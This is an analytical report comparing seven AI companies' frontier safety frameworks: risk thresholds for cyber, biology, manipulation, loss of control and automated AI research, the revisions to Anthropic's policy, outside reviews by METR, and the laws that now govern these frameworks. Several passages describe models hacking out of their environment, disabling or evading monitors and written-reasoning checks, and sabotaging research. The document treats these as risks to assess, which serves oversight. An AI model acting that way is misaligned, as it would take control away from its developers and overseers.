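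The case for dropping cyber is weaker if hacking leads to other kinds of harm. OpenAI warns that a model able to exploit all software could let one person attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model might also hack its way out of the closed environment it runs in, or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, points out that cyber is the only category in which a High rating triggers this requirement. If OpenAI had dropped cyber as well as persuasion, it would have lost the main trigger for protections against its own models.

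Anthropic covers that danger more directly, through its threshold for misaligned AI. The remaining threat is a human attacker. Once a model can significantly help novices with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that using the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendation is not limited to chemical and biological harm, so read literally it covers a cyber catastrophe. But it applies only after a model has crossed the chemical and biological weapons threshold, and a model that was very good at hacking but poor at biology might not cross it.

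### Starting from the catastrophe

Meta calls its method "outcomes-led". It starts with a catastrophe it wants to prevent and holds workshops to find scenarios that could cause it. It then works out which abilities or tendencies a model would need to contribute to each scenario, and tests for those. The framework has eight outcomes: three in cyber, three in chemistry and biology, and two for loss of control. Meta works in this order because it expects the outcomes to stay much the same while the abilities of models keep changing.

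Like Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI consider the paths that could lead to harm, but the thresholds they publish are abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its critical levels at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one.

Meta takes its release plan into account when it rates a model's risk. If the model will stay on Meta's servers, testers give it useful tools and see what it can do. If Meta plans to publish the weights, testers also train the model further, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. The same model might therefore be a moderate risk as an app and a high risk as a download. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and OpenAI considers the release plan later, when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

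Starting from outcomes also led Meta to treat fraud on an enormous scale as a catastrophe in its own right, which none of the other six companies does. In this scenario, AI runs tens of thousands of fake accounts, wins victims' trust and launders their money. A company that started from hacking ability might never have identified this threat, because the fraud involves very little hacking. Meta has probably also seen many scams on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns.

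In the end Meta still has to test abilities, as everyone else does. Its cyber assessment starts with simple challenges, each with one target and minimal defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. If every attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

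1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

which reaches 75 per cent when *q* is about 13 per cent. A model that fails six attempts out of seven can therefore still trigger the next round, so this is a cautious filter. The next round uses networks with several machines and standard defences, as well as large real programs. Until testing is complete, Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not release it. In Meta's example, a single break-in from start to finish that sets off no alarms is enough to confirm the rating.

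No other company among the seven publishes test scores this specific in its framework. The outcomes are vaguer. Meta wants to prevent "significant financial loss" but gives no figure, and it keeps the detailed steps of its scenarios private because it is still weighing transparency against security. Outsiders can see the catastrophic outcome and the test, but little of the argument that connects them.

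### Manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A model reaches Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new tests for this risk, some with human participants.

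Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory. It recommends fairly modest security for a model at that level, arguing that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also describes its approach as exploratory, but prefers to look for influence campaigns after release. Both companies consider the science young, but they disagree about whether to set a threshold before it matures.

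Microsoft and xAI list manipulation as a risk but set no threshold for it. Microsoft is researching how to test for it and meanwhile bans customers from using its AI services to manipulate people. Anthropic, Meta and Amazon have no manipulation category in their frameworks. Meta may leave it out because its criteria exclude harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy, which Meta handles through other safety work.

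### When the model is the threat

Companies differ on whether a model crosses a misalignment threshold if it can often evade a simple monitoring program but reveals what it is doing in its written reasoning.

Google DeepMind's "stealth and situational awareness" level applies when a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is one of the lower "tracked" levels that the company introduced in April 2026. Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk from a model that reaches this level, including the risk from high-stakes use inside Google.

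The same model would fall short of OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control, which requires a model to reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The model might fall below this threshold as a chatbot but meet it once engineers let it edit the code that trains its successor.

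xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative" and difficult to specify. It adds that many of them assume hacking skills, which it already tracks. This is a reasonable point about a model that copies itself across the internet, but a model can sabotage research with access that its developer gave it, and needs no hacking to do so. xAI does measure deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it has some relevant evidence even without a threshold.

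Meta lists the controls that would have to fail before loss of control led to catastrophe: the ability to assess a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. It chose not to list the catastrophes themselves, because many may be impossible to foresee. This partly answers the objection to Anthropic's eight pathways, since an unforeseen threat may still have to get past the same monitors. But some threats would not have to. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models neither disabled the monitoring nor hid from it, so Meta's published scenarios would not have described those failures.

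### How much faster is too fast

Thresholds for automated AI research look easier to compare because some contain numbers. Anthropic's applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's Critical level applies if models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Either threshold can also apply if AI could do the work of the company's own researchers.

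AI progress compounds, so the gap between a twofold and a fivefold speedup is larger than it looks. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one and multiply the scale by 9², or 81. Five times the original rate would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000. If both companies measured progress this way, a company whose research had tripled in pace (9³, or 729) would be far above Anthropic's twofold threshold and far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical definition. It would probably have reached OpenAI's High level, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

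OpenAI's Critical level comes later than Anthropic's threshold but has stricter consequences. Reaching it halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold triggers extra security work, record-keeping and an outside review, but the company makes no general promise to stop development.

The other companies give no figure. Google DeepMind's lower level for AI research applies when AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, and Amazon's applies only when AI can fully automate the research. Meta's scenario is that new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them, so the limit depends on how fast it can evaluate. On this view, a company that doubled its testing staff could safely move somewhat faster, which seems sensible, but a company could also approach the limit just by cutting its testing budget.

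### The biological thresholds, word by word

The case that providers agree is strongest in biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of six member companies and finds "slight variations" on one core threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

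xAI has no close equivalent in its current framework, although it recognises that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking such weapons.

| | Who gets help | How much | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift" | "Reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | "Create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
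| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" | Succeed at complex chemical or biological work | No general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | "Develop and deliver" a known CBRN threat | Tools available now |
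| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Create" known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |

All six companies worry about someone who is not a leading expert getting a weapon that was previously out of reach. But a threshold is supposed to separate models that need stronger safeguards from models that don't, so the differences between the companies' thresholds are minor only if all six would usually sort models the same way.

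Suppose a model helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but doesn't help them spread it. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the novice can create the threat, so the model crosses it. The model probably crosses Meta's too, because growing the pathogen is complex biological work. Amazon's threshold requires the person to "produce and deploy" the weapon, and Microsoft's requires them to "develop and deliver" it, so the model could fall below both. Anthropic would have to decide whether help with growing the pathogen counts as significant help with the whole task. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many graduates could release the pathogen without help, because if some could, the model raises the expected harm even though it doesn't help with that step.

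The providers also describe different actors. An electrical engineer has the science education that Anthropic and Microsoft describe, but perhaps not the *relevant* background that OpenAI requires. Google DeepMind describes its actor by resources rather than skill, so an unemployed virologist could fit its description but would hardly count as a novice for OpenAI.

Two of the thresholds have changed since the Forum compared them. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" any CBRN weapon. Its baseline was the online resources of 2023, and its assumed attacker had funding and up to a year. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons and has no stated baseline or time limit. It also has "and deploy" in place of "or deploying", which on a literal reading makes the threshold harder to reach. Google DeepMind's old threshold concerned help with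 scientific protocols for a "low-resourced actor" who might cause mass casualties. The new one includes people with medium resources and depends on expected harm.

The Forum was right about the shared concern, and "slight" was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. The Forum also acknowledged that developers disagree over baselines, and that words such as "significant" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is too much. It recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards. Rough agreement is enough for that purpose, but not for comparing two companies' claims that their models are under the threshold.

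### One model under seven frameworks

Imagine a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software by itself. In biology it gives a graduate somewhat better advice than a search engine, with frequent mistakes about laboratory work. In conversation it changes people's minds more often than professional campaigners do. Each company's framework would require different tests before release:

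| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold to test against | Help to novices and to expert teams | Nothing |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels | High and Critical levels | No threshold, monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Its one cyber level | Two levels, for significant and severe harm | An exploratory level |
| Meta | Simple challenges, then realistic ones | Tests for each scenario | Only where it helps with scams or break-ins |
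| xAI | Benchmarks of ability and of refusals | Benchmarks that it "may" use | A listed risk, with no specific test described |
| Microsoft | General screening, then a detailed assessment | General screening, then a detailed assessment | A method still under research |
| Amazon | Its one cyber level | Its one CBRN level | Nothing |

Companies often test more than their frameworks require, so a company may test for a risk even where its cell is empty. But it can drop such a test without breaking any commitment.

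Six companies' frameworks would cover the model's hacking ability, but only Google DeepMind would test its persuasiveness against a separate threshold. The verdicts on biology would be the hardest to predict. The model's advice might look like a large improvement over the tools of 2021, but Microsoft, which takes account of what people can already get from downloadable models, might find that it adds very little.

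Before any detailed assessment, Microsoft uses general benchmarks to screen models for reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as precursors of dangerous abilities. This screening would pick out a model that was exceptional at programming, but it might miss one that was exceptional only at virology. Microsoft says that it wants to move towards testing for dangerous abilities directly.

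A model that is good at both hacking and persuasion may also be more dangerous than its separate scores suggest. It could persuade an employee to reveal a password instead of looking for a flaw in the software. Meta allows for this by listing the writing of personalised phishing messages among the abilities that would help an attacker break into a network. The combination is easier to miss in a framework that puts hacking and persuasion in separate domains or leaves persuasion out.

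### Experiment or self-interest

Threat models may vary between providers because nobody yet knows which ones are right. If all seven companies used the same list, they would miss the same risks, so it is useful that Meta looks at scams and Google DeepMind at manipulation. The companies also learn from each other. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta and based its capabilities and safeguards reports partly on Anthropic's.

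Some of the borrowing between providers does not look like learning. xAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's legal document. OpenAI then describes its tiers, but xAI's sections on its four risks contain none. xAI's definition of harmful manipulation also matches Google DeepMind's almost word for word. Legislation also explains some of the recent convergence. xAI took its four domains from the EU's code of practice, and Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control in an update that it attributes to that code and to laws in New York and California.

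There is also evidence that threat models differ because companies choose definitions that suit them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. xAI (2025) said its December framework outlined quantitative thresholds, but six months later the sections on its four risks gave no numbers. Google DeepMind allows itself to argue that its own release adds little risk if a rival's equally capable model is poorly protected. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

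OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion drew similar suspicion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi rejected the company's explanation that persuasion did not fit its criteria. He quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would seem to meet any severity criterion, and a company might prefer not to measure how close it was to building one.

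Self-interest doesn't fully explain why companies choose different domains, and differences of judgement about which harms are worst probably account for much of the variation. A self-interested company would tend to leave out the dangers that its own models or products come closest to, and some choices fit this pattern. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and its models have broken into real computer systems. Meta runs some of the world's largest social networks and has no threshold for manipulation. Other choices don't fit. Google owns YouTube and does have a manipulation threshold. OpenAI kept cyber on its list and had to pause some of its training as a result. Anthropic kept its threshold for automated research, which METR thinks it may already have crossed.

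The differences in baselines and in the meaning of "significant" are harder to defend as experiments, because experiments need comparable results. If two companies report that their models give novices no significant help, nobody can tell whether they have found the same thing. The Forum suggested in 2025 that the industry might agree on what counts as significant, and called the choice of baseline an open question. Companies could make some progress without settling either issue if each kept its own threshold and also reported its biological trials against one shared baseline. This would require an extra control group.

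## What is written down, when, and who checks it

A provider that claims to cover biological weapons may have only named the domain. It may also have published the scenarios that worry it, and it may have decided before testing which results would count as dangerous. People often treat these steps as one, although a provider can take any of them without the others. Naming the domain shows outsiders roughly where the provider is looking. Publishing the scenarios lets a virologist point out a route that the provider has missed. Deciding in advance which results would count as dangerous makes it harder for the provider to explain away a bad score.

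Most providers name risk domains but publish little detail beyond that. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies as of autumn 2025 and found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The other five named domains, but the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included no list of scenarios, specific modelling methods or complete risk models. Meta outlined its scenarios. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Its models withhold detailed help at those steps, but xAI did not combine them into scenarios. Anthropic has since published its eight pathways to sabotage in its risk reports rather than its framework.

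### Fixing the result before the test

Even an honest provider can fool itself if it decides what the results mean after seeing them. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and the provider has five tests, each with a 30 per cent chance of wrongly giving a result below it. A provider that chooses one test beforehand has a 30 per cent chance of getting the wrong answer. If it instead runs all five and then chooses which to believe, the chance that at least one is wrong is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming that the tests' errors are independent.

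Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It stopped because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests chosen ahead of time could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks in its policy with ones it considered better, arguably without making the policy update this required. It now describes dangerous abilities in advance but says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has them.

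That is a fair objection to choosing tests years ahead, but a provider could write down the tests for each new model, and the scores that would cause concern, a week before testing starts and leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator. Medical researchers register their trials for much the same reason. Meta's rule about solving 75 per cent of its simple hacking challenges is the closest any large company's published framework comes to this.

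### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to record

In every risk report, Anthropic has to specify its threat models and explain how it chose them. They must cover at least the four dangers that have thresholds in its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. They then share the report and internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

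OpenAI's framework calls for its Safety Advisory Group to approve threat models internally, and outsiders see only the parts OpenAI chooses to release. This at least makes particular people responsible for a bad threat model. But colleagues who have worked on the same problems for years may well share a blind spot that outsiders might notice if they could see the full threat model.

Anthropic's reports reach readers late. Its August report, published on the 14th, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. By 9 November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Its policy partly fills such gaps by requiring a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy also requires one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment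 or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as significant in both cases.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws now deal with the same documents, and two of them are in force.

| Law | Status | Harm it covers | What a large provider must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Large-scale damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no casualty figure | A framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office |
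| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A public framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | A similar public framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

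Only the European rules explicitly call for scenarios. A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories follow a set process to identify systemic risks and always include four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They develop scenarios for each risk and model it with methods at least as good as the state of the art. They also carry out open-ended testing, which might reveal unlisted dangers. The results go into the model report, which officials read in full and the public sees at most in summary.

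California defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Europe defines systemic risk, and its definition covers less. The harm has to happen in one of a few ways: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack might therefore not count if a hacker directed the model closely at every step. The harm also has to come from a single incident, so forty separate poisonings that killed ten people each would not count. A campaign of mass manipulation before an election could be a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside California's definition.

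SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds, but not to publish scenarios. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

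New York's legislators originally set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's, so a company that complies with SB 53 will probably have little to add about its threat models in January.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps it separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover every obligation. The two documents need different definitions of "catastrophic". In the policy, the word refers to dangers such as existential threats, whereas 51 deaths are enough under California's SB 53. The law also covers some cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold.

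A company might also keep two documents to protect itself legally. If it can be fined for breaking its framework, it will want the framework to contain only promises it is sure of keeping. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises this suspicion about another document, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. He asks whether Anthropic set the goals apart in this way to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size, but a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

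The separation also affects revisions. If the Responsible Scaling Policy is not the framework that California regulates, Anthropic can probably change a threshold in it without having to publish a justification under state law. Anthropic publishes its reasons anyway, although they can be very short. The voluntary and legal documents also overlap a good deal. GovAI considers the information in the risk reports broadly consistent with what California and the EU code expect companies to report.

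### Twelve frameworks and 780 scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can see the basis for each score it received.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

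Risk identification is the part of the study closest to threat modelling. It covers classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how a risk turns into harm. The median score was 16 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 47 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. A reader who does not know how much risk a company will accept cannot tell whether it has set its thresholds in the right place.

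The study measures companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, so a company with a different but workable approach could lose marks. Several of the frameworks have since changed, Anthropic's the most. But unrealistic standards are unlikely to explain the gap between 18 and 54 per cent, because each practice counted in the higher figure had already been adopted by at least one company.

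### Two thresholds, before and after

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a changelog. Anthropic keeps a changelog and old versions of its policy online, which makes it easier to criticise than companies that do not. Two of its thresholds changed substantially between *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4.

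| | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.4, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel weapons:** help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| Attackers | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" |
| Damage | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| **Automated research:** pace | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Double the rate expected without much AI help, and double the fastest sustained rate seen without it |
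| Evidence | A finding that a model could do this | Faster progress that Anthropic observes or expects, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to more acceleration |
| Another way to cross | None stated | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |

Between February and July, the threshold for novel weapons became harder to cross in the kind of help it requires, but easier in how severe the weapon must be. A model that gives a team a lot of help towards a weapon ten times worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace the specialist the team lacks, would cross only the February threshold. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, would cross only the July one. The change in the kind of help probably matters more in practice, because a model is likely to become a useful assistant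 to weapons designers well before it can replace one.

The research threshold is harder to compare. Version 3.0 left it unclear what had to double. In April Anthropic explained that it had meant the pace of overall AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ widely. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling everyone's productivity makes progress only 41 per cent faster, and doubling the pace requires four times the productivity.

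In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity, which was whether AI crosses the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed because the easy discoveries are gone, but it stays steady because AI does so much of the work. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI. But if a large supply of new chips removed the other obstacles, progress could jump with little warning.

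### Moving the line, or drawing it properly

The dates make the changes look worse than the wording alone does.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the threshold | Model at around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic finds a model below its lower research threshold, but says this is getting hard to establish | Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 drops that lower threshold | Opus 4.6 |
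| 2 April | Version 3.1 defines the doubling as faster AI progress | Mythos Preview, in April |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 rewrites the novel-weapons threshold | Mythos 5, in June |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 rewrites the research threshold | Mythos 5.1, on 1 September |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the research threshold | Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

The February change is the strongest evidence for the charge of moving the line. The lower threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, along with its commitment to make an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed it. However, Anthropic had already begun writing sabotage reports for its strongest models without waiting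 for them to cross it, and version 3.0 of the policy made regular risk reports compulsory. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of the model on 9 June, so Anthropic was almost certainly testing the model, or about to, at the time of the change. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. That might have been enough to meet the threshold as worded in February, but outsiders cannot tell whether the resulting weapons would have been far worse than COVID-19. The changelog explains the change in a single clause. Anthropic included a section on it in its August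 risk report, about two months after Mythos 5 came out.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects a company to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones, but he thinks they change the rules too easily, especially when a model is about to test them.

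Anthropic had little to gain in practice from keeping Mythos 5 below the novel-weapons threshold, because crossing it mainly calls for wider biological protections, which Anthropic was already introducing. The early definitions also had faults that needed correcting, such as a threshold that readers could take to mean two quite different things. Anthropic releases a model every month or two, so any correction was bound to come near a release.

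Events in November count against the most cynical reading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The words "observe or expect" in version 3.4 allow this. Version 3.0 required a finding about what a model could do, and the day before the filing Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The revised wording therefore probably led Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner than the original would have. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so it had not rewritten the threshold again after declaring it met.

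Outside pressure may have helped. Five days before the filing, METR had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so small differences in wording could determine whether the models crossed it. A company that gives investors a false impression in a filing also takes a legal risk that it does not take with a blog post.

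Anthropic's present rules let it publish a new version of the policy as late as the day it takes effect, without advance notice to outsiders. It could make future changes less suspicious by reporting whether the next model crosses the threshold under both the old wording and the new. Readers could then see whether the change had kept the model below it. Statistical agencies similarly publish both the old and new series for a while when they change how they calculate inflation.

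### What providers hold back

Some secrecy about threat models is reasonable. A good scenario for a biological attack identifies the stage where most attackers fail and the kind of advice that would get them past it, which is information an attacker would want. For threats from the model itself, the concern is that a detailed public account of how a company monitors its models could end up in the training data of later ones.

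These arguments are stronger for withholding the details of a threat model than for withholding its outline. A company can say who the attacker is, roughly which stages it has considered and how much damage it fears without helping anyone carry out the attack, and several already do. An outline would let a reader notice that a company had considered only novices, or only attacks that begin with a known pathogen.

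Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports for reasons that include legal requirements, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July, it has had to disclose each redaction and aim to justify it briefly. The same update, version 3.4, guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, whereas version 3.0 gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. One of the checks it relies on is that employees who have read the full report can object if the public version is misleading, and 200 readers are still enough for some of them to do so.

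Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information could serve safety if faster progress is dangerous, but any company would also want to keep it from competitors. A reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it saw, but has to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusions.

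### Who reviews the reviewers' text

Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied between reviews. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. For the review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. For the November review of the section on automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

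Even an unused veto could do harm, because a reviewer who knows about it might soften a sentence in advance without anyone else finding out. The November terms are better on this point because a reader can at least see that something is missing.

Reviews also tend to be published after the decisions they concern. The misalignment review came out 67 days after the August report and the research review 83 days after it, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. In his post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz worried that outside reviews would come too late. Late reviews can still improve the next decision. After METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original because it addressed the report as METR first received it.

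These reviews went beyond what Anthropic's policy requires. The policy requires a full external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. In those cases, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days and to judge whether its redactions are justified. GovAI called the conditions narrow and concluded that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework".

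November's declaration should have widened those conditions, but it is unclear whether it did. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has said that it met the threshold as a company, through its expected rate of progress, but that Mythos 5.2 did not. Read literally, these statements may mean that there is no highly capable model yet, and so no compulsory review. Anthropic could clarify this before the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, by saying which models, if any, the declaration covers.

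## Whether the chosen threats decide what the system card reports

Few people who want to know whether a new model is safe will read the provider's framework or its risk report. They are more likely to read the system card, or a news story about it. If the provider's threat models are too narrow, the card may be too narrow as well. A simple argument concludes that it has to be:

1. A provider builds its safety tests from its threat models.
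2. The system card reports the results of those tests.
3. Nobody tests for a danger that is not on the provider's list of threats.
4. So the list of threats decides what the card reports.

The list of chosen threats might determine which results appear in the system card, how prominently they appear, or what the provider concludes about safety. A card could report many results on unlisted dangers even if the provider's conclusion depends only on the listed ones.

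### From the threat to the test

Providers build their tests of dangerous abilities from threat models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices trying to make a known biological weapon is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. All four of its tests for the High threshold cover tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. They would show little about whether the model could help a novice whose main problem was finding a supplier, although OpenAI also uses red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies.

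Anthropic paid more attention to suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Anthropic's biological tests for Claude Opus 4, which included the trial on acquiring weapons and a test of whether the model could evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The institute found no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1, whose developer had no public framework.

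The list also influences what outsiders test. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an agreement about AI research and development, which is one of the threats in Anthropic's policy. METR had access to the model for ten working days, tested it on five tasks, and considered whether AI had dramatically sped up research at Anthropic or would now do so. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's system card accurately describes the outside findings as "consistent with" the company's own decision on automated research, but a reader could easily think that METR had checked more than it did.

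### Sorting the results

One way to check whether providers test only for listed dangers is to sort the results they publish. The count below covers three documents from autumn 2026:

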